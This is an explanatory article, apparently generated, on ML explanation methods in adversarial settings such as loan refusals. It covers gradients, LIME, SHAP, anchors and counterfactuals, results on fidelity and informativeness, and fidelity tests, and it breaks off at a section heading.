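# Choosing between robust explainers and explanation verification in adversarial settings

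## What can go wrong with an explanation, and who might want it to?

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. Many of the most accurate ones, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that even their builders struggle to follow. An explainer is a method for explaining such a model's output on a given input. The explanation may be a score for each input feature (a feature attribution), a rule, or a change to the input that would have altered the output. Developers use explainers to find faults in their models, and some researchers have proposed that companies use them to meet legal transparency requirements.

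An explanation can mislead by accident, when the explainer simplifies a model that does not simplify well. The setting is adversarial when someone with influence over the explanation gains if it misleads. Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy. A robust explainer is designed so that a stated kind of adversary cannot change its explanations much. Explanation verification checks, by test or by proof, that a given explanation is true of the model or that its provider computed it as agreed. The two remedies guard against different people, so it helps to know first what an explanation looks like and who could tamper with it.

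### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose a hypothetical bank scores applicants on 20 features and lends to anyone who reaches 600 points. Its model is far simpler than a real one, because each feature adds or removes points in proportion to its value. One applicant scores 570. She matches the average applicant on 16 features and differs on four.

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Points against the average |
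|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | +2 per £1,000 | −20 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −15 each | −15 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £8,000 | −3 per £1,000 | −12 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | +1 per year | −3 |

The average applicant scores 620, and the four differences cost this one 50 points.

The simplest explanation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature rises slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines it, for a model that outputs a probability $p(x)$, as the vector $\nabla p(x)$ at the input being explained. The sign of each entry gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength. For the loan applicant, the gradient is the "points per unit" column plus 16 more slopes for the other features. Late payments have the steepest slope, −15, but only because of the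 units. If income were measured in tens of thousands of pounds, its slope would be +20.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method generates artificial inputs around the applicant, runs the bank's model $f$ on each, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

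Here $z'$ is the artificial input $z$ rewritten in terms a person can read, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to inputs near the applicant, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, typically by capping the number of features. Since the invented loan model is linear, LIME with a cap of three features would return roughly "late payments −15, debt −3, income +2". On a curved model it returns something like an average slope over a neighbourhood, and someone has to choose how wide that neighbourhood is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts LIME as a variant of the gradient.

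SHAP answers a different question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and used it to divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features. Write $v(J)$ for the model's average output when the features in a set $J$ keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. With $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

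$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \not\ni j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\big).$$

With 20 features there are 524,288 sets $J$ for each feature, so software usually approximates the sum or exploits the model's structure. For a linear model with independent features, the sum equals the feature's weight times its difference from the average. The last column of the table shows these values: income −20, late payments −15, debt −12, years at address −3. Income now ranks first. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change from the applicant's current values, while SHAP describes the effect of the applicant's differences from a typical applicant.

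Lundberg and Lee proved that only one explanation that adds up scores in this way satisfies three properties: the scores sum to the output; a missing feature scores zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall. The provider still has quite a lot of choice because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes $v$ as given. Somebody has to decide what "the rest vary" means and over which population. If the average income in the reference population were £30,000 instead of £40,000, the applicant's income score would be zero, with no change to the model or the decision.

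An anchor is a rule that almost always determines the model's output for the inputs that satisfy it. It specifies where it applies, which a list of slopes does not. For the loan applicant, the rule might be "if income is at most £30,000 and there are at least two late payments, the loan is refused". Its precision might be 0.96, meaning that 96% of applicants who satisfy the rule are refused, and its coverage 0.08, meaning that 8% of all applicants satisfy it. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) required a precision of at least 0.95, which they estimated from samples because nobody can compute it exactly for an arbitrary model. In a model of 400 boosted decision trees trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for the prediction "bad loan" was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For some applicants with middling scores, the anchor also had to include the loan amount.

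A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have produced another result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. In the invented model, the same £15,000 of extra income would add the missing 30 points, as would two fewer late payments or £10,000 less debt. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but finding the smallest change requires deciding how many pounds count as much as one late payment. Wachter and colleagues left that choice open and suggested that several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one.

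### Fidelity, stability and integrity

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Integrity is whether the provider, the party that runs the model and hands over the explanation, computed it with the agreed explainer, settings and data, for the model that made the decision. A good result on one of these is not evidence for the others, though people often treat it as if it were.

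Suppose the bank uses one scorecard for incomes below £30,000, which relies mainly on late payments, and another for incomes above, which relies mainly on debt. Two applicants with incomes £20 apart, on either side of that threshold, could both be refused and receive gradients that rank different features first. Both gradients are exact, so the explanations have perfect fidelity but poor stability. The instability, if it is a fault, comes from the model. An explainer that smoothed out this difference would hide the change in scorecard, which the applicants might want to know about.

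A high stability score alone doesn't show that the explanations are true. A bank that tells every refused applicant "your income was too low" has a perfectly stable explainer, but the explanation is false for anyone turned down over late payments.

LIME's explanations can have integrity without fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An auditor who reran the agreed code on such a model would get the same list as the bank and approve it, even though the list misdescribed the model. Correctly run code can also produce unstable explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced uncertainty in LIME's explanations to how the method is trained, which includes the random sampling of neighbours. The LIME paper itself had called the method fairly robust to sampling noise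 because distant samples carry little weight. The effect of this noise will vary with the model and the number of samples, but an explanation that changes between two runs on the same application can hardly be stable when the application itself changes.

Finally, an explanation can be true and still break the agreement. Suppose the bank has promised to report the smallest counterfactual by an agreed measure of distance, and that counterfactual is "two fewer late payments". The bank instead reports the £45,000 income, which is also true. The applicant cannot easily raise her income by half, but she could have disputed a late payment that the bank had recorded by mistake.

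### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Whether such failures are a nuisance or a threat depends on the interests of the people involved. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings, and most later work relies on this distinction. In a cooperative setting, the party that provides the explanation and the party that receives it want the same thing. The paper's standard example is debugging, where a developer who asks why a model made an error has every reason to choose the most revealing explainer. Other examples are scientific discovery and a company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it.

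A standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant wants to contest the decision, perhaps as discriminatory, and the bank chooses the explanation knowing that the applicant may use it against the bank. University admissions, job applications and bail decisions involve the same conflict of interest. Whether a setting is adversarial depends on who wants the explanation and why, so the same loan model can be used in both kinds of setting. The setting is cooperative when the bank's own engineers are looking for a bug, and adversarial when a customer questions a decision.

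A bank may prefer a vague explanation even if it hasn't discriminated against anyone. Wachter and colleagues list more ordinary motives, including trade secrets and the fear that applicants will learn to game the system. They write that applicants want to understand the decision, contest it, and know what to change next time. Bordt and colleagues argue that a false explanation doesn't help with contesting a decision or doing better next time. They add that honesty between people usually depends on repeated dealings, in which someone caught lying loses trust. This incentive may be weak for a bank that deals with a refused applicant only once.

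The provider can also mislead without stating anything false. On the German Credit dataset, which happens to have 20 features like the loan model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual under a common type of model. All of them are true of the model and the bank picks which one to send. (How much any such explanation reveals about a complicated model is a separate question, on which Günther and colleagues have proved some discouraging results.)

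### Adversaries by what they control

Bordt and colleagues treat the provider as the adversary, which fits the refused loan but is too narrow in general, because an applicant or the supplier who sold the bank its model can also have reasons to interfere. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted manipulations by whether they change the data, the model, both, or the explanation itself. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a systematisation of the same field, sorted them by the adversary's reach, from a single input up to the whole system. Together, the two schemes give four positions from which someone can interfere in the bank's case.

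| The adversary controls | Who that could be | What changes | What can stay the same | Does a robust explainer help? | Does verification help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input | An applicant or a loan broker | The explanation, the decision or both | The model; the form looks almost identical | Yes, for small changes | Little |
| The model | The bank's modellers or an outside supplier | Explanations for many applicants at once | Accuracy, or nearly every decision | Partly | Yes, with access to the deployed model |
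| The explainer's settings | Whoever configures the explainer | Which features head the list | The model and every decision | No | Yes, if the parties fixed the settings beforehand |
| The data used for the audit | Whoever selects the records | How much a feature such as sex appears to matter | The model and every decision | Little so far | Only if the verifier controls or can trace the data |

The clearest evidence about changes to the input comes from images. Baniecki and Biecek show a picture that the model labels "dog" both before and after a change too small to see, but the explanation changes drastically. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explainers, distinguishes this from the reverse case, in which the prediction changes but the explanation barely does. A broker who wanted an approval to look routine would aim for the reverse case. The image results apply only partly to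 loan forms, because forms contain categories and whole numbers, for which "too small to see" has no obvious meaning. Noppel and Wressnegger also warn that two of their own mathematical results may fail for such features.

An adversary who controls the model can cause larger effects. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Slack and colleagues on a model that predicted violent crime in US communities from their racial make-up. After the manipulation, LIME and SHAP explanations could rank one or two irrelevant features above race, although predictions for real communities still depended on race. Noppel and Wressnegger cite a manipulated image model that produced the same chosen explanation for every input. They also describe a stronger adversary, a provider who controls the entire system and so fits every row of the table. This provider can give explanations that describe a different, fairer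 model than the one making the decisions. Comparing decisions will not expose this, because the original model still makes all of them. Baniecki and Biecek report experiments by Merrer and Trédan in which a user needed an impractically large number of queries to detect such a provider.

Choosing different settings can change an explanation without any tampering. Bordt and colleagues ran four explainers on one person's prediction from a single model with 12 features. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the most to the ninth. They also built a toy example in which using one population group instead of the whole population as the reference data moved the attribution almost entirely from one feature to another. This shows that the effect exists, but not how large it would be at a bank. Baniecki and Biecek also describe altered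 data that made the sex of patients look more, or less, important to a model of heart-attack risk than it was.

Careful reading doesn't offer much protection either. In a user study that Baniecki and Biecek summarise, manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 participants, who gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had correctly judged the sentiment of a film review.

### What each remedy covers

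"Robust" means little unless the adversary is specified. Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use the same phrase for different guarantees, and proposed a common form for them. In this form, a robustness notion requires that whenever two inputs meet a given restriction, their explanations meet a given constraint. For the bank, one such notion would be that if two applications $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ lie within distance $\delta$ of each other and receive the same decision, then their explanations differ by at most $\varepsilon$, up to a change of scale.

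Varying the parts gives a hierarchy of robustness notions. The strictest requires all explanations to be identical, as with the bank that tells every applicant "your income was too low", and Noppel and Wressnegger set it aside as useless in practice. A more reasonable notion limits the difference between two explanations to $K$ times the distance between the inputs. Within a radius $\delta$, this implies a difference of at most $K\delta$, so it is stricter than a plain cap of $\varepsilon = K\delta$, which still allows a sudden jump of up to $\varepsilon$ between two almost identical applications. The guarantee can hold around one applicant or for every pair of applicants. The latter is much stronger, and sometimes no useful value of $\delta$ achieves it.

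No single notion of robustness stops every adversary, because a requirement that blocks one can help another. If the bank expects an adversary who changes explanations but leaves decisions alone, it only needs to require similar explanations for nearby applications with the same decision. An adversary who also flips the decision escapes that requirement, so the bank might extend it to all nearby applications, whatever the decision. But that helps the broker, who wants to turn a refusal into an approval while keeping the explanation as it was. The bank could instead require explanations to change sharply whenever the decision flips, but that helps an adversary who wants to change both and does not care what the new explanation says. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far these requirements conflict.

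All of these notions concern changes to the input, so robust explainers belong in the first row of the table. They only partly address the second row. Some methods bound the effect of limited changes to a model's weights, and others make LIME and SHAP harder to fool, but Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed models with hidden triggers. They reported the same gap for poisoned data, the fourth row. A robust explainer doesn't help with the third row, because the person choosing the settings is using the explainer as its designers intended.

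The verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or the applicant, instead takes the explanation as delivered and checks its fidelity, its integrity or both. What they can check depends on their access, meaning whether they see only outputs, can choose their own queries, or can inspect the model's weights. A fidelity check addresses the second row, as long as the verifier can query the model that makes the decisions and not a copy kept for inspection. It helps much less in the third row, where many different settings give explanations that are each true in their own terms. The useful check there is integrity, which requires a record of the settings written before the dispute began. In the fourth row, a provider can follow the agreed procedure exactly but on a skewed set of records, so the verifier has to draw the records or obtain proof of where they came from. Verification is weakest in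 the first row, because the explanation of a doctored application can be true of the model and correctly computed, and so pass every check.

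## When does an explanation tell you anything about the model?

An explanation can be true, stable and correctly computed without telling its reader anything new about the model. If a bank tells an applicant that she scored 570 and explains the score by saying that the model gave her 570 points, the explanation has perfect fidelity but adds no information. Günther and colleagues require, at minimum, that an explanation rule out some behaviour of the model that the output alone left possible. They prove that gradients, SHAP, most anchors and most counterfactuals fail this requirement when the model could be arbitrarily complicated, even if an honest provider computes them exactly. The same explanations meet the requirement if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough.

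### What an explanation rules out

The definition depends on what the recipient already knows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the applicant considers possible, for example all decision trees. The bank's actual model is $f$, her application is $x_0$, and the explanation is $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$. The output lets her discard every model that would have scored her differently, and the explanation may let her discard more:

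$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Several anchors or counterfactuals can be valid for the same decision. With these types of explanation, a model $g$ remains possible if the explanation the recipient received would also be valid for $g$.

Discarding a few models is too easy a test. A decision tree's output is flat between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who hears that the gradient is zero can discard only the trees with a cut at exactly her own values, which tells her next to nothing about how the model treats anyone. Günther and colleagues therefore bring in other people. Draw $n$ applicants $S=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ at random, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for the set of all lists of outputs that the models in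 $\mathcal{F}$ could give them. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

An explanation tells the applicant something about the model if, for some group size, there is a chance of drawing a group of applicants for whom it rules out a list of results that the output alone allowed. If that chance is zero for every group size, the explanation is fully uninformative, and the applicant can still suspect anything about other people's results that she could suspect before reading it.

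An explanation passes this lenient test if it rules out just one pattern of results in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant, provided that real applicants can fall in that neighbourhood. Failing is therefore serious, but you may still learn little about the model from an explanation that passes.

How informative an explanation is also depends on $\mathcal{F}$. For linear models, the score and the gradient together determine the whole model. But an applicant who already knew every slope would learn nothing from the gradient.

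### How fast the gradient can change

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a smooth model and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant scores 0.6. With the features rescaled so that distances between applications are meaningful, the gradient at her application has size 0.2. She might conclude that moving one unit in the direction in which the score falls fastest, which is against the gradient, would lower her score to 0.4 and the bank would refuse the loan.

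If all she knows is that the model $f$ is differentiable, its gradient at her application tells her nothing about how it scores other applicants. To prove this, take any other differentiable model $g$ that scores her 0.6, and any finite list of other applicants. With probability 1, nobody on the list is identical to her, so some small ball around her application contains none of them. A third model can equal $f$ in the inner half of the ball, equal $g$ outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between. It has the same score and gradient as $f$ at her application, but the same output as $g$ for everyone on the list. Since $g$ could give those people any scores, the gradient doesn't rule out any scores for them.

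A limit on the size of the gradient doesn't help her, because a ripple too small to notice can still set the slope at a single point. Knowing that the model is a polynomial doesn't help either if its degree could be anything. Günther and colleagues prove the same for models that stay within a tiny $\varepsilon$ of a straight line. Two such models could agree to three decimal places on every applicant and still have opposite gradients at her data point.

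What all these sets of models have in common is that the gradient can change arbitrarily fast. A curvature bound $\beta$ prevents this by requiring $\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le \beta\|x-y\|$ for all pairs of inputs. With that bound (and a limit on the gradient's size) gradients are informative, and the proof shows how far the applicant can trust hers:

$$\big|f(y)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)\cdot(y-x_0)\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y-x_0\|^2.$$

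One unit against the gradient, the straight-line estimate is 0.4 and the margin of error is $\beta/2$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the score there lies between 0.35 and 0.45, so the decision certainly flips. If $\beta$ is 1, the score could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9, and she cannot be sure of a flip at any distance in this direction because the upper limit never drops below 0.58. The gradient is still informative with $\beta=1$, since it confines the score a tenth of a unit away to between 0.575 and 0.585, but she needs $\beta$ to be below 0.2 to be sure of a flip somewhere in this direction.

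Günther and colleagues show that gradients are also informative when the bound holds only near the applicant, if the provider states the gradient, a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. Stability alone doesn't support conclusions about nearby applicants, but a true gradient with a known stability limit does. The applicant has to trust the limit or get a proof of it, because no finite number of queries can rule out rapid changes in the gradient between the queried points. Developers can also train a model to keep its curvature low.

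### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other explainers follow the same pattern, although "simple" means something different for each.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a bounded gradient; any polynomial | A function with bounded gradient and curvature; a polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients |
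| SHAP | A tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one per feature | A tree of at most a stated depth |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of at most a stated depth |
| Anchor, precision exactly 1 | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the closest | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of at most a stated depth; a function with a known maximum slope, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
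| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the closest | – | A tree of unlimited depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The SHAP result is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant. But her scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. When features are continuous, a random group of other applicants shares none of her values. A deep enough tree can then put each of them in a tiny separate leaf, assign any output there, and correct the average elsewhere without changing her SHAP scores. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so once a sample has used them all, none is left for correcting the average. The negative result holds even for models that add up one contribution per feature, where SHAP should work best because it recovers each contribution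 exactly (measured from its average).

An anchor seems more informative because it covers a whole region. At a precision of exactly 1, every applicant in that region gets the same result. At 0.96, 4% of them get the opposite result, and the rule doesn't indicate which ones.

A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan on £45,000" describes only one point, and the model could still refuse the same applicant on £45,100. If the provider guarantees that no closer counterfactual exists, the applicant learns that everyone nearer to her than that point is refused too. Practical software searches by rules of thumb and can't give this guarantee, and Günther and colleagues show that finding the smallest change along single features is not enough. An alternative is to know the maximum slope of the model's score. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more, the counterfactual scores 0.55,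 and the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance. The bank must then approve everyone within half a unit of the counterfactual.

If one explanation is fully uninformative, any finite number of them together is too, because a sufficiently complicated model can satisfy each one in its own small region. The exception is anchors whose rules overlap, since two imperfect rules may together pin down a region exactly.

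### Inputs unlike any real applicant

SHAP has another weakness that doesn't depend on deep trees. The usual version varies features by replacing their values with other people's. This can combine a 22-year-old's age with someone else's 30 years at the same address, creating an off-manifold input, an artificial input unlike any in the real data. The model wasn't trained on such inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, and it affects both honest and dishonest providers.

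Günther and colleagues isolate the effect with a model of two features. They divide each feature into five bands, giving a grid of 25 cells, and the model's output is constant within each cell. SHAP is informative if applicants occur in every cell. But if the two features always move together, all real applicants fall in the five cells on the diagonal. An applicant's SHAP scores then depend on the eight other cells in her row and column, which decide nobody's loan. Anyone who already knows the average score therefore learns nothing from SHAP about how the model treats any real person.

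Two models can make the same decision for every real applicant and still have different SHAP scores. A provider with something to hide can therefore pick the model with the more convenient explanations, and no record of past decisions can show that it did so. The effect can be large, as with the manipulated crime model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes cases in which SHAP gave no credit to the sensitive features, even though the model relied entirely on them.

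Restricting SHAP to realistic combinations removes this freedom but introduces a different error. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that a version of SHAP can give large scores to features the model ignores when it fills in values conditional on the known ones.

### One decision, many explanations

Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the provider's side. They argue that even someone with full access to a complicated model will not find a single true reason for its decision, because the model contains only distances, slopes and boundaries, and each explainer summarises some of them. They compare this to clustering, where nobody can say which of two reasonable groupings of the same data is correct. Tests can rule out explainers that ignore the model altogether, but many defensible ones remain, each with its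 own settings. When SHAP and DiCE attribute the same prediction to different features, an examiner has no principled ground for calling either wrong.

The choice of model adds to this freedom. On a dataset of diabetes patients with 10 features, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when the two models agreed on a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ considerably. For two models of similar accuracy (76% and 74%) on the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had no such counterfactuals. A bank can therefore choose among similarly accurate models to get the explanations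 it prefers, and an examiner would struggle to object.

In the same study, SHAP explanations of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy. Both sets of explanations may be faithful to their models, but their similarity means that a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence of a sensible model. Bordt and colleagues illustrate most of these effects with a handful of individuals, taken in order from the test data rather than hand-picked, so the experiments are stronger evidence that disagreement happens than of how often it happens.

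Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measure how often explanations change in a narrower case, where the explainer, model and applicant all stay the same. They ran SHAP five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 reference records, and found that explanations could change even for confident predictions. For one applicant whom a neural network refused on the German Credit data, two runs had no feature in common among their top three. That case was extreme, since the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs across that dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with 10 features, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs with the same type of network. A better sampling method only reduced this to 32.0%.

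SHAP and DiCE may disagree because they answer different questions, but these runs all estimate the same quantity, so at least some of them are inaccurate. Compressing the reference data into clusters made the runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the quantity they estimated. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, the resulting top three features differed from the full-data answer by more than the study's benchmark for disagreement.

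Repeating the explanation would at least expose the problem. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 decisions once, or roughly 10 seconds each. Repeated runs for every customer would take a lot of computing time, but for one disputed loan a bank could run the explainer ten times and report how much the results varied.

### From all possible models to one trained model

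A bank deploys one tree, or a few hundred, each of finite depth. The theorems concern what the recipient of an explanation can conclude from what she knows, not whether that model is explainable. For an engineer who has the model, $\mathcal{F}$ contains only that model, so there is nothing left to rule out. For an applicant who knows only that the bank uses trees, $\mathcal{F}$ contains all trees of any depth. Telling her the maximum depth makes SHAP informative, but perhaps only barely, because the proof relies on a sample large enough to use up every leaf, and a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves.

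The framework also counts only certain conclusions as information, which is arguably too strict. An anchor with a precision of 0.96 counts as uninformative, because the model could approve every member of any particular group that satisfies the rule. Yet an applicant picked at random from those who satisfy the rule has a 96% chance of refusal, which most people would call information. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work, so for now "uninformative" means only that no conclusion about other applicants is certain, though some may still be likely.

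The theorems also fit loan forms imperfectly because, although they cover tabular data, they assume continuous features. The SHAP proof further assumes that no other applicant shares any of her exact values, but on a real form, thousands of people share the value "two late payments". If the bank sorts each of its 20 features into five bands, there are about 95 trillion possible forms. If all of them could occur, SHAP would be informative, as it is on the full grid of 25 cells, but the proof would require a sample that covers practically all of them. The theory does not cover text or images.

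Experiments can test whether trained models behave as badly as the theorems allow. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a related result about feature attributions, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the model could be any of a moderately rich set, then in the worst case these attributions predict whether raising a feature would raise the output no better than random guessing. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the outcome with what the attributions suggested. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables are often quite simple, in which case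 the theorem about gradients is too pessimistic for them.

SHAP's poor result may partly reflect how its scores were interpreted. To predict the direction of an effect, the researchers took a higher SHAP score as a sign that raising the feature would help, as some practitioners do. This interpretation fails even on a linear model, where SHAP is exact. In the invented scorecard, the applicant's income has a SHAP score of −20 because she earns less than average, although more income would raise her score. But SHAP was also near chance at identifying whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which does not involve direction.

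Explanations can still suggest hypotheses. Günther and colleagues accept them as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. A developer who suspects from a SHAP score that the model relies on postcodes can change the postcodes and run it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs such direct testing needs to come with a guarantee. For ten features, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

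## How should fidelity be tested before deployment?

How informative an explanation can be depends on the model, so a bank has to test its explainer on the model it plans to deploy. Researchers have proposed dozens of fidelity metrics, which often give conflicting results because they test different claims. So a bank should decide what it is claiming about the model when it gives an explanation, choose a test of that claim, and confirm that the test can distinguish real explanations from deliberately damaged ones. Even then, a good result on a random sample of applicants is weak evidence that explanations are faithful for the applicants an adversary would pick.

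### The main tests

**Local agreement.** The most direct test compares predictions. For LIME, a tester can generate 100 inputs near the applicant and count how often its linear model $g$ and the bank's model $f$ reach the same decision. Agreement on 95 of them sounds good, but if the bank would refuse 95 of the 100 anyway, an explanation that predicts refusal for everyone does just as well. Comparing scores instead of decisions avoids this problem:

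$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(z_i)-\bar f\big)^2}.$$

Always predicting the average score $\bar f$ now earns 0, and a perfect explanation earns 1.

SHAP scores the features of one applicant but doesn't give a prediction for anyone else. To get predictions for other people, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, average each feature's SHAP scores over people with similar values of that feature, which yields one curve per feature. Adding up the curves' values for a new person gives a prediction. Across 13 real datasets, these predictors reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME. Rescaling each curve to fit the model raised LIME's $R^2$ to 0.76, so much of its shortfall was due to scale.

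**Deletion and insertion.** A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, one after another, and measures how fast the output moves. Let $s$ be the model's support for its decision (for a refusal, the points total with its sign reversed) and $x^{\setminus k}$ the application with its top $k$ features replaced. Over $L$ steps the deletion score is

$$D=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus k})\big],$$

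and higher is better. Insertion starts from a neutral application and restores the features in order, so a good explanation brings the support back quickly.

On the invented scorecard, the neutral values are the average applicant's. In SHAP's order, the refused applicant's total rises from 570 to 590, 605, 617 and 620, and $D$ is 30.4. In the gradient's order, which takes late payments and debt before income, $D$ is 27.8. SHAP's order does better, but only because of how the test alters features. If the test instead adds a random amount of up to one unit to a feature, the gradient's order does better, because late payments move the score by up to 15 points and income by up to 2.

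*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. Explainers that multiply each slope by the feature's value are among the best possible when the test replaces features with zero, while plain gradients are among the best when it adds random noise. In experiments on an image classifier with more than 15 explainers and over 2,000 images, the deletion ranking also depended heavily on the replacement value. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the model's training data.

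**Infidelity.** This test treats feature scores $\phi$ as a forecast of what happens when the input changes by a random amount $I$. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where lower is better. The scorecard's gradient has an infidelity of exactly 0. For SHAP, the result depends on what $I$ stands for. If it marks income as replaced by the average, SHAP forecasts a difference of −20 points, the actual difference is −20, and the error is 0. If $I$ lowers income by £1,000, the forecast is still −20 but the actual difference is 2, and the squared error is 484. The SHAP scores are the same in both cases, but the £1,000 version wrongly uses them as slopes.

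**Model randomisation** replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, in stages, and reruns the explainer after each stage. If the explanations barely change, they can't depend on what the model learned. The tester can report the rank correlation between the feature scores before and after randomisation, where a value near 1 is a failure. Picard and colleagues recount that the original version of this check exposed explainers whose output depended only on the image. A bank whose model is a set of decision trees has no such weights to randomise, but it can retrain the model on shuffled repayment records. A pass is weak evidence of fidelity, because an explainer that returned random numbers would pass too.

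A tester can also plant the ground truth by building a model whose reasons are known. Suppose the model uses only late payments and debt. The tester takes the explainer's top $k$ features, with $k=2$, and computes the share that are correct, $|\text{top-}k \cap \text{planted}|/k$. The rule has to be built into the model itself, not just its training data. If debt and income move together in the data, a trained model may learn to use income instead of debt, and a faithful explanation would then be scored as wrong. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, similarly object to datasets in which people have marked the "correct" reasons, since a model may not use the evidence a person would. A planted test also covers only the planted model, so an explainer that passes on a two-feature rule may still fail on a model with 400 trees.

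Deletion tests produce off-manifold inputs, so the output may change because the application is unusual rather than because the deleted feature mattered. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes each record's $k$ top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model $f_{-k}$, and measures the loss of accuracy relative to the original model $f$, $\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(f_{-k})$. Blank fields are no longer unusual inputs for the new model, because its training data contained them. ROAR requires a training run for every explainer. Its score also depends on how much information the remaining features carry, which may not reflect what the deployed model used. If income and debt are near-duplicates, deleting one barely lowers accuracy, even if the original model relied on it alone.

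### A model on which the tests disagree

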